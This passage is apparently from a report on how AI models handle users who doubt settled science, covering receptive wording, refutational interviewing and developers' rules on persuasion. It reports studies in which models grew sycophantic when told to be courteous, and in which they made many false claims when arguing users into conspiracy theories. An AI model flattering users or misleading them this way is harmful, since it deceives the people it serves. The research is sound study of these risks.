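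The user had just pointed out that scientists use the word, so when the assistant writes "a very common misunderstanding", it assumes ignorance the user hasn't shown. It then lectures the user on a definition and gets it wrong, as string theory shows. It also guesses at a religious motive, though the user never mentioned religion, and offers comfort for distress the user never expressed. It gives no evidence for evolution.

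Defining "theory" helps a student who asks what the word means, and a believer who is afraid of losing their faith may be glad to hear about religious biologists. These replies are condescending when the assistant decides what is wrong with the user without evidence from the conversation.

### What talking down does to listeners

Psychologists have tested open insults more directly than condescension. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* found that hostile rebuttals persuaded bystanders almost as well as neutral ones, and better than silence. But readers rated the hostile rebuttals much lower on competence, by 0.80 standard deviations. If one reader of each version were picked at random, the reader of the neutral version would give the higher competence rating about 71 times in 100.

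These experiments only suggest that tone affects people's opinion of the speaker more than their opinion of the claim. The evidence is limited because being the target of rudeness is different from watching it, and a reply may be patronising without containing any rude words. A user's opinion of the assistant still matters, because the same user may come back with another question.

*The AIMS approach*, an article on vaccine conversations, describes a growing agreement among clinicians that overwhelming hesitant parents with facts doesn't work. It also cites claims that such "data dumping" can make parents more hesitant, but this is doubtful because researchers have seldom managed to reproduce backfire effects. It is more plausible that facts fail to persuade parents when they have nothing to do with what is worrying them.

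### Conversational receptiveness

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to identify wording that makes people seem willing to engage with an opposing view. When government executives discussed contentious policies in pairs, those who scored as more receptive were more popular as teammates and advisers. Their partners' ratings of their receptiveness predicted this, but their own ratings didn't. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them, though they may have picked milder disputes. The researchers then turned the algorithm's findings into a short recipe. When writers followed it, readers found their messages more persuasive and were keener to work with them.

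The recipe is now called H.E.A.R., which stands for hedge your claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other perspective, and reframe to the positive. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) added six more features. A language model scored 2,860 texts from 0 to 4 on each feature, and the researchers fitted the weights that best predicted how receptive human raters had found the texts. The examples below are new.

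| Feature | Example | Weight per point |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the other person to say more | "Which part of the evidence seems weak to you?" | +0.18 |
| Acknowledging their perspective | "I can see why the word sounds tentative" | +0.13 |
| Emphasising agreement | "We both want evidence to decide this" | +0.12 |
| Hedging | "I think", "in some cases" | +0.11 |
| Positive reframing | "Let's look at what would settle it" | +0.04 |
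| Stating disagreement | "I disagree" | −0.08 |
| Negation | "That isn't true" | −0.10 |
| Dismissive "just" or "only" | "You're just repeating a slogan" | −0.12 |
| Confrontational questions | "Do you even know what a theory is?" | −0.12 |
| Hostility | "Only a fool would say that" | −0.35 |

By these weights, open disagreement lowers a reply's overall score only slightly, and far less than contempt does. A reply with the maximum score for both negation and stated disagreement loses about 0.75, and an equally strong invitation to say more adds back 0.72.

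Hedging is the only ingredient that can make a reply on settled science inaccurate. "Humans may have evolved from earlier apes" sounds more receptive than "Humans evolved from earlier apes", but it understates the evidence. Hedging accounts for less than a fifth of the positive weight in the table, so an assistant can state settled facts without it and hedge only about what is uncertain, such as what the user meant. The weights are a rough guide, since the score they produce explains less than a quarter of the variation in human ratings.

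A receptive answer to the message about evolution could be this:

> You're right that scientists call evolution a theory, and some theories have turned out to be wrong, so we have to judge it by the evidence. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor. One sign of this is that human chromosome 2 matches two chimpanzee chromosomes joined end to end. Is there a part of the evidence you find unconvincing?

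The assistant states common ancestry without hedging, credits the user with what they got right, and closes with a question that lets them explain their own reasons.

An assistant can follow such a recipe whatever attitudes it has, if any. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* recommends working on people's wording rather than their attitudes, partly because the other person can observe only the wording. The executives' inaccurate self-ratings also suggest that a developer should ask readers, rather than the model, how the model comes across.

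### When courtesy counts as sycophancy

Developers try to train sycophancy out of their models, but some of the tests they could use may penalise receptiveness. Isley and colleagues distinguish *substantive* sycophancy, in which a model's judgement shifts towards the user's, from *social* sycophancy, in which its manner is flattering or overly accommodating. They measured social sycophancy with four existing indicators: whether a reply validates the user, gives advice indirectly, accepts the user's framing, and sounds positive.

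The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top-ranked comment judged the poster to be in the wrong, and compared human comments with replies from four language models that reached the same verdict. Replies that scored higher on social sycophancy also tended to be more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was nearly 0.7 for a second set of open-ended questions.

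To test whether receptive wording raises the sycophancy score or is only correlated with it, the researchers had a model rewrite the human comments along H.E.A.R. lines while keeping their verdicts. The rewrites were 1.5 standard deviations more receptive, and another model judged that 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. Their sycophancy scores still rose sharply, and almost every rewrite counted as validating or as more positive than the original.

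Some of this overlap comes from the study's design. The rewriting instructions called for a show of listening first, and the validation test counts much the same thing as sycophancy. The instructions for judging framing also contained a stray passage about validation, which may have inflated the scores a little. But the overlap is also the researchers' point. An assistant that writes "I can see why the word sounds tentative, but humans did evolve" concedes nothing about evolution, yet it could still score worse on a test of this kind.

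To find out whether people value such wording, Isley and colleagues showed 200 participants pairs of replies with the same verdict, one original and one rewritten. Rewriting raised the quality ratings of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the rewritten version. The gain in quality ratings was 1.66 points among participants who themselves thought that person was in the wrong, so sympathy for the person doesn't explain it.

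The gain was only 0.13 points for replies that language models had written. Those replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human comments, so there was less to improve. Today's assistants are probably in a similar position, and may improve more by dropping the lecture and the guesswork than by adding another courteous phrase.

Adding courtesy also carries a risk. To measure substantive sycophancy, the researchers gave models each story twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of "Person A". A pair of replies scored 1 if the model blamed the user less in the user's version, 0 if it blamed them more, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means the model didn't lean towards the user overall. They then used 200 posts to test two ways of making a model more receptive.

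| Model | Before | Told to be more receptive | Judged first, then reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 means that, out of every 100 pairs, the model went easier on the user in 12 more pairs than it went harder. Asking for a receptive manner changed some of the verdicts. The last column shows results for answers that the model wrote first and then reworded with a tool, while staying faithful to the original judgement. Receptiveness still rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, and the verdicts hardly changed.

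The researchers tested only moral advice, where people can reasonably disagree about who was at fault. They also measured participants' stated preferences, not what anyone did after reading a reply. The same method should be easier to check on settled science, because a developer knows the right answer and can compare the reworded version with it. The danger may be just as real there, though. Isley and colleagues cite work showing that training models to be warmer can make them affirm more of users' false beliefs.

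### The empathetic refutational interview

Doctors who talk to hesitant patients have a similar problem, and some have tried a method designed for it called the *empathetic refutational interview*. It is based on the idea of *attitude roots*, which the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding introduced. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) describes attitude roots as the fears, ideologies, beliefs and identities that make someone want to reject a scientific consensus. For example, a general distrust of powerful institutions may lead a patient to say that vaccines exist to enrich drug companies. Answering only the claim about profits leaves the distrust unchanged, but attacking the distrust makes the patient defensive.

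The interview has four steps. The sample wording here is for a parent who thinks the MMR vaccine is a money-making scheme.

1. **Elicit concerns.** The doctor asks an open question and listens for the attitude root. "What bothers you most about this vaccine?"
2. **Affirm.** The doctor grants what is reasonable in the answer without endorsing anything false. "You're right to ask who profits from a medicine."
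3. **Refute, with the root in mind.** The doctor explains why the claim is wrong and offers another explanation that the patient can accept without giving up the underlying value. "But governments that pay for this vaccine would save money by dropping it if it didn't work."
4. **Give the facts.** "Measles kills one to three of every thousand children who catch it."

The Communication Initiative's *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions* summarises four online experiments in which Dawn Holford and colleagues tested the steps with 2,545 people in the United Kingdom, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided. Participants read a forum discussion between an opponent of vaccines and a medical professional. When the professional affirmed the opponent's concern first, participants were far more supportive of the refutation and the information that followed.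 They also found tailored refutations more compelling than the control replies. However, the effects on accepting vaccines were small, and the participants were again reading someone else's conversation.

Fasce and colleagues tested the method in doctors' surgeries in Romania. They assigned 30 general practitioners to training in the interview, training in motivational interviewing, or no training. *Motivational interviewing* is an older counselling method in which the doctor draws out the patient's own reasons for change, asks permission before offering information, and doesn't refute the patient's claims. The doctors then talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about flu or HPV vaccination.

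Willingness to be vaccinated rose by 1.79 points among patients whose doctors had learned the refutational interview, by 1.26 with motivational interviewing, and by 0.43 with untrained doctors. This comparison overstates the benefit of the refutational training, because that group started out the most negative and had the most room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between doctors, patients' general attitudes to vaccines no longer differed between the groups, but the refutational group was still more willing to be vaccinated than the control group. Patients reported booking 28% more vaccination appointments than the control group with the refutational interview and 34% more with motivational interviewing, but only the difference for motivational interviewing was statistically significant.

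Each group had ten doctors, so one or two unusually good talkers could have shifted these results. Still, patients were about as satisfied with doctors who used refutation as with the others, which suggests that correcting patients doesn't annoy them as feared.

Learning the method did not stop every doctor from being condescending. One doctor trained in refutation told the researchers about choosing whom to talk to, saying it is harder to explain immunisation to a patient who "only knows how to mix sand with cement". Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have since tried out shorter courses in two British studies, reported in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*.

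An assistant can borrow most of this, with two changes. A patient expects a doctor to ask questions, but a user who asks a direct question expects an answer, so the assistant should usually answer before asking its open question. It should also be wary of diagnosing attitude roots. A doctor discovers the root by listening, but an assistant with one sentence to go on would be guessing at motives, which is part of what spoiled the first reply about evolution. Until the user says more, the assistant can only affirm something they have said. Granting a partial truth is the safest affirmation, because anyone can check it. The doctors also learned to offer praise, but praise from an assistant can easily become flattery.

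### Evolution and religious belief

Many people who reject evolution do so for religious reasons. The biologists Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell have spent about a decade studying how college teachers can reduce the conflict that students see between evolution and their faith. About a quarter of American biologists belong to a religion, while most of their students do, so a teacher may know little about what a student thinks is at stake.

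In an early test, students took a two-week module on how religion and evolution might be compatible, and the number who saw a conflict fell by about half. The class had only 60 students, and there was no comparison group. According to Scientific American (2017), the researchers then cut the module to six minutes, and unpublished results suggested that the shorter version also reduced the perceived conflict.

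Their largest study had no experimental treatment. Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, surveyed 6,719 students on 55 courses in 14 states before and after they learned about evolution. Afterwards, the students also reported how far their teacher had given examples of religious people who accept evolution and had left students free to decide whether to accept it. Highly religious Christians came to accept human evolution more if they had noticed such examples. Students of every religious background and of none accepted it more if they had felt free to decide.

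This doesn't show that the teaching caused the change. Students who had come to accept evolution may have remembered their teacher as more respectful. Researchers found that recordings and course materials from six teachers mostly matched what students reported, but individual students' memories could still have been biased. Randomly assigning students to different versions of a lesson would be a better test. Aini and colleagues say that few studies compare students who experienced these practices with students who didn't, and that some researchers would prefer to teach the science without discussing religion.

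Barnes and Brownell's review of the research, announced by Arizona State University's RISE Center, mentions resistance to the method in its title. Some instructors say their job is only to teach evolution, not to make students accept it. Barnes told the National Center for Science Education that teachers who avoid the subject leave students believing that their religion has to conflict with evolution.

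A deeper objection is that "evolution is compatible with your religion" is a theological claim. It is false for someone whose faith requires a literal six-day creation, and a biology teacher or a chatbot has no standing to tell them otherwise. In a forum thread on *Using a Reconciliation Module Leads to Large Gains in Evolution Acceptance*, one participant asked whether it would be right to tell believers a lie if it kept them in the faith. The same question applies to biology, since a comforting claim about religion doesn't become true because it helps students accept evolution. Barnes concedes in *Profiles in Science Engagement with Faith Communities* that religion and evolution do sometimes conflict.

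The objection is much weaker against the practice that Aini and colleagues measured. Their original questionnaire included an item on whether the teacher had indicated that evolution and religion can be compatible, but they dropped it because it fitted poorly with the rest. The items they kept were about examples of religious scientists, leaders and church members who accept evolution. An assistant can say that such people exist without interpreting anybody's scripture. If a user says, "I can't believe in evolution because I'm a Christian," the assistant can reply that many Christians, including some biologists, accept it, that others think it contradicts the Bible, and that it's up to the user to decide what their faith requires. It shouldn't bring any of this up with a user who hasn't mentioned religion.

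### Whether soft wording reads as a concession

Some defenders of science worry that readers mistake courtesy for agreement. If a reply opens with "You're right that" and ends with "it's up to you", a user who skims it may think they have won the argument.

The worry is partly justified, because a speaker who is trying to be courteous can concede a point without noticing. Claude and Gemini made such concessions when Isley and colleagues told them to be more receptive. A Romanian doctor trained in motivational interviewing described no longer contradicting patients: "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'." The doctor then shows the patient another side of the matter, but by then has already endorsed what the patient said, even if it was false.

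There is less evidence that listeners mistake real disagreement for agreement. In Holford's experiments, affirming people's concern made them more receptive to the refutation, and the method slightly reduced support for anti-vaccine arguments. One would expect the opposite if people had heard the affirmation as an endorsement. Students who felt free to reject evolution ended up accepting it more. None of this is conclusive. For instance, Isley and colleagues had a model check that rewriting hadn't changed the verdicts, but didn't ask participants what verdict they thought each reply had given.

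A harsher tone wouldn't obviously help, since hostile rebuttals were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Politeness doesn't seem to add much persuasive power either. *Just the facts* reports an experiment in which 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, under eight sets of conditions. The conversations weakened people's beliefs even when the model only supplied information without trying to persuade, or when participants were told that it was trying to change their minds. The effect disappeared only when the model had to argue without counterevidence. The psychologist David Rand told Nieman Lab that a version instructed to drop the politeness and rapport-building "still works just as well".

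So an assistant shouldn't cut evidence to make room for warmth. But those participants had agreed to take part in a study, and an ordinary user who feels patronised can stop reading before reaching the evidence.

The assistant can avoid most of the ambiguity by being kind to the user while stating the fact plainly. For example, it could say, "I can see why the word 'theory' sounds tentative. Humans did evolve from earlier apes." A reply like "You may have a point, but many scientists believe humans evolved" makes the fact itself sound uncertain.

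## Whether an assistant should try to change the user's mind

A developer can train an assistant to give a doubtful user an accurate answer and then stop, or to keep arguing until the user accepts that humans evolved. The first reply may be the same either way, but the two assistants will act differently when the user says "I still don't buy it" or changes the subject.

Informing someone means choosing what to say so that they get an accurate picture of a subject, while persuading them means choosing it so that they end up with a particular belief. People can persuade using only true statements, so an onlooker often can't tell the two apart. The distinction matters because AI systems can change people's minds.

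### What conversations with AI achieve

Most of the research builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In it, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their reasons for believing it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, then argued with them for three rounds, answering those reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. About a quarter of them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker checked 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

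The facts seem to have produced most of the change in belief, as the *Just the facts* experiment suggested. Many psychologists had expected facts to have little effect because they thought conspiracy beliefs met emotional needs. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, add that the same evidence works when people think they are talking to a human expert. The AI probably has an advantage because it can immediately give a specific answer to whatever reason a person offers, which few human experts can do across many subjects.

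Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues have applied the method to climate scepticism. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) lists doubts about climate and vaccines among the views that such conversations have shifted. A trial on the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical and other cancers, is less encouraging. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*, Sehgal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 930 hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four conditions: no message, official public health material, or about three minutes with one of two chatbots.

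The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. The official material raised it at least as much, and more than the chatbot that wrote short, conversational replies. The chatbots' effect had faded after 15 days, but the official material's effect remained after 45.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also compared conversation with a written alternative, and the conversation worked better. They tested whether a model could talk people out of conspiracy theories that were only days old, when there was little evidence to cite. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analyzed 472 Americans in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views of the event.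 Half of the participants talked to a Google Gemini model instructed to change their minds. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts, and a quarter discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The table shows how much further the debunking conversation moved people than each alternative did, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Trump: against cats and dogs | Trump: against fact list | Kirk: against cats and dogs | Kirk: against fact list |
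|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in one's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up | −7.0 | −3.2 (may be zero) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (may be zero) | −0.1 (may be zero) | +5.1 | +2.2 (may be zero) |

These effects are modest for a conversation of about seven minutes, and smaller than those for old conspiracy theories. With few facts available after the Trump shooting, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution, asking open questions and pointing to credible sources. The researchers didn't vary these strategies, so nobody knows which helped. People may also give up a week-old belief more easily than one they have defended for years.

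The later results are mixed. Two months after the first experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump, and people who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it. Only 270 of the original believers answered that survey. The larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance.

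The HPV trial and these experiments differ in too many ways to tell why written material did so well in the trial and so poorly in the experiments. For instance, the official HPV material was meant to encourage vaccination, while the 15 facts about a shooting weren't tailored to anyone's theory. A conversation seems most likely to help beyond written material when the user has a specific reason for doubt that a leaflet doesn't cover.

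Neither kind of experiment is much like ordinary use. The participants had agreed to take part, but some still left. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking conversation, compared with 3 who quit the one about cats and dogs, although the debunking group was only twice as large. A user who came for help with homework and found the assistant trying to change their beliefs would have less reason to stay. Most of this research also concerns conspiracy theories, whereas someone who rejects evolution because of their faith may not be relying on any factual claim that a model could refute.

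### Arguing people into false beliefs

The same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers allowed it to lie in all but one of the studies. Afterwards, they debriefed the people it had misled and had a model correct its false claims.

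| Model and instructions | Belief after arguing against | Belief after arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

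On average, the models raised belief about as easily as they lowered it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made no detectable difference. One participant rated the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49% before the conversation and 99% after it. After the correction, the rating fell to 10%.

GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it had instructions to, and argued against it in most of the others. People who talked to it when it had those instructions ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Companies have since replaced all four models, but the results show that a developer can build a capable model that, unlike the other three, mostly won't follow such instructions.

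Arguing for the truth had some advantages. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Corrections more than reversed the effect of arguing for the theory. People were also more careful in public than in private. Hearing the case against a theory lowered the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, and possibly not at all.

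The participants couldn't reliably tell when a model was misleading them. In the first two studies, they rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and found its arguments stronger. They had picked theories they found half believable, so its arguments supported what they already suspected. A developer that judged its assistant by such ratings would be rewarding it for promoting conspiracy theories.

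Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but barely less effective at arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it still promoted the theories with some success. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. This is called *paltering*, and checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch it.

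*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a related problem. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Conversations dense with factual claims were the most persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

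Nobody had told those models to lie, but they seem to have run short of good facts and kept making claims anyway. This matters even to well-intentioned developers, because training a model to make users accept vaccines would create the same pressure as training one to win votes. The early fact-check found one misleading claim in 128, but it doesn't settle the question, because that model was prompted to persuade but had not been rewarded in training for changing minds.

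### The rules developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, had a default headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the assistant should inform people without influencing them. In OpenAI's example, the user believes the Earth is flat. The assistant should give the scientific view once and, if the user objects, say that people are entitled to their beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI rated a firmer answer that repeated the evidence as worse.

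In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the rule against trying to change the user's mind, arguing that it is good when information does so. This seems right, because an assistant can't give a flat-Earther a good account of the evidence and also ensure that it has no influence. Taken literally, the rule would require the assistant to prefer the less convincing of two accurate answers. Under the rule, the user's insistence was also a reason to stop mentioning the evidence, which comes close to sycophancy.

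OpenAI had dropped that heading by February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version with a chapter called "Seek the truth together". In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, the chapter begins by forbidding the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes manipulation, hiding relevant facts, refusing to discuss controversial subjects, and "selective emphasis", which covers misleading users with true statements.

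Under a clause on taking an objective point of view, the assistant should stress the positions with the most scientific support on factual questions, and set out the considerations without taking a stance on most moral questions. When there are several views, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality. It may explain that a theory has no evidence, but it should not "try to persuade the user".

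So the ban on persuasion survived in a narrower form, and it conflicts slightly with the rest of the chapter. Under the rules on honesty, withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is a kind of lie. The assistant should also be willing to challenge a user's thinking, and it shouldn't change the facts in its answer because the user has taken a side. An assistant that follows these rules will often change minds. The most likely reading is that OpenAI accepts this but forbids the assistant from making the user's agreement its goal.

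Users can also ask to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", and the assistant should make the case for taxes. The wrong answer is "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" The 2024 version recommended a similar reply to the flat-Earther, but that user hadn't asked to be persuaded.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the reasoning behind these rules. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. By that logic, the benefit to society doesn't justify an assistant campaigning for vaccination. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so an assistant should keep to them even when a user sounds annoyed. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through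 its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

That promise doesn't extend to every product built on its models. The October 2025 text gives other companies wide freedom to make an assistant argue one side, such as opposing affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know. A supplement seller could presumably make an assistant argue against vaccines, though rules against deception might prevent this.

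The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, one of which is human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) says the model can take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

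The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about users who may be making a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that the model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Its example is an angry email that the sender might regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A flat Earth example has the same problem. A parent who has read the CDC's page on autism and is putting off a vaccine is a much harder case.

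The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats this as a question of honesty. It says Claude may influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. As a test for manipulation, it says something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Claude should also protect users' ability to reason for themselves and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could add up. But this reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if that is unwelcome.

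Anthropic's text comes close to separating contested questions from settled ones, and is clearer about the distinction than OpenAI's text. It doesn't say how long Claude should keep trying to change a user's mind after the user has heard the evidence and rejected it.

The US government also has rules, but only for the models it buys. An order President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. *Truth-seeking* means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means it doesn't slant its answers towards what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan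 judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Neither principle requires false balance, and an assistant that plainly says humans are warming the planet satisfies the first. The difficulty is who decides what the principles require. An official who relied on the CDC's revised autism page could read the order as requiring a model to treat a link between vaccines and autism as an open question, and a supplier could cite the same words to defend the studies. The order contains no method for settling such a dispute, and a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to accept the official's reading.

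### How hard to press

The rules allow three policies. An assistant could inform users without trying to change their minds. It could use accurate evidence to try to reduce false beliefs on settled questions. Or it could inform by default and argue for a conclusion only when the user asks or when harm is imminent.

There are serious arguments for trying to change the user's mind. Measles can kill a child who had no say in whether to be vaccinated, and a doctor who mentioned the vaccine once and then changed the subject would be doing a poor job. More than a billion people use AI, so even a shift of a few percentage points in opinion could protect many children. Someone persuaded by good evidence and a sound argument has used their own judgement, so withholding the argument would be an odd way to protect their autonomy.

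But an assistant can provide the argument without trying to change the user's mind. In *Just the facts*, conversations that only supplied information still weakened people's beliefs. An assistant that only informs therefore gives up less persuasive effect than it seems to, as long as it fully answers the user's reasons. It would give up much more by replying with the single polite sentence that OpenAI recommended for the flat-Earther in 2024.

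The assistant's goal matters most when it decides what to leave out. Suppose a parent asks whether the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes autism. An assistant trying to inform the parent will mention that the reviews of that vaccine were inconclusive and explain why this isn't a sign of danger. An assistant trying to get the child vaccinated has a reason to talk about the MMR vaccine instead, because the studies of it are better. Every sentence would be true, but the parent would come away with a false idea of the evidence. If they later found the reviews, they would have good reason to distrust what the assistant said about MMR as well.

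Another reason for restraint is that the assistant may be wrong. In 34 of the conversations after Charlie Kirk's death, the model, which had been instructed to correct people's beliefs, wrongly told them that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting.

Some rough arithmetic shows when this risk is worth taking. Suppose a persuasive assistant moves people 12 points towards its own view, true or false, as GPT-4o did when it was free to lie. If it is right with probability p, then

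average movement towards the truth = 12p − 12(1 − p) = 12 × (2p − 1)

When an assistant argues for claims on which it is right 99% of the time, people move nearly 12 points towards the truth on average. The gain falls to 2.4 points at 60% accuracy and to zero at 50%. These figures are illustrative, and an assistant that uses only accurate arguments would do less harm when it is wrong. Still, the figures suggest that persuasion does little good outside settled questions, and that an assistant must be good at recognising settled questions before it argues for anything.

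The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. If a thousand doctors are each wrong about 1% of questions, they will be wrong about somewhat different things, so a patient can benefit from a second opinion. A model that is wrong tends to give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. This is the shared fault from the worked example about evidence, but here it affects a whole population of users. The fault is easier to find when an assistant shows its reasons than when it concentrates on winning agreement.

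Disagreeing with users damages their trust less than developers might fear. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants trusted AI slightly more afterward, even when the model had argued against a theory they found plausible. But people who already trusted AI were also easier to persuade in either direction, so a developer whose assistant has earned users' trust has more reason to be careful with it.

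On balance the third policy seems best, provided that the assistant informs generously by default. It should say what is true, explain why, and answer each new reason the user offers. Answering a user who argues back isn't pressure, because they are taking part in the discussion. If they say only that they remain unconvinced, the assistant can ask what would change their mind or drop the subject. It shouldn't bring the subject up again later while helping them with something unrelated, such as a recipe.

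An assistant can try to persuade a user who asks it to, because the user has set the goal. Someone who writes "convince me that evolution happened" should get the best accurate case. Someone who asks for the best case against evolution, perhaps for a debate, can have that too, and OpenAI's rules allow it. But the experiments show that a one-sided case can change people's views even when most of its claims are accurate. The assistant should therefore say that it is giving one side of a settled question. It should also explain briefly where the argument fails, unless the user has made clear that they don't need that.

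Harm is harder to define. Nearly every false belief about vaccines or the climate could contribute to harm somewhere, so an exception for any possible harm would make persuasion the default again. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a separate rule from the February 2025 version, "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and the word "imminent" is a useful limit. The harm should depend on a decision the user is about to make. A parent's choice about a vaccine can meet that test, but one person's opinion about the cause of global warming almost never does, however serious the warming is.

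Even then, what changes is whether the assistant raises the subject unasked. The standard of accuracy stays the same, and so does the user's right to decide. Suppose a mother has said that she is putting off the MMR vaccine for her one-year-old, and then asks for help planning a trip to a city with a measles outbreak. The assistant could begin its answer like this:

> Before you fix the dates, you should know that measles is spreading there, and a one-year-old who hasn't had the MMR vaccine has little protection. The vaccine takes about two weeks to work, so it's worth calling her doctor this week. Here's a plan for the four days.

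An assistant that only answered questions would have left out the first two sentences, and one determined to persuade her might have withheld the plan until she agreed to call. If she replies that she has made up her mind, the assistant should help with the trip and not mention the vaccine again unless she brings it up or something important changes, such as a case of measles at the hotel.

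## How language models respond when users doubt settled science

The advice so far assumes that an assistant will stand by its account of the evidence when a user objects. It may not, because developers train assistants partly on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

### Why training could make a model retreat

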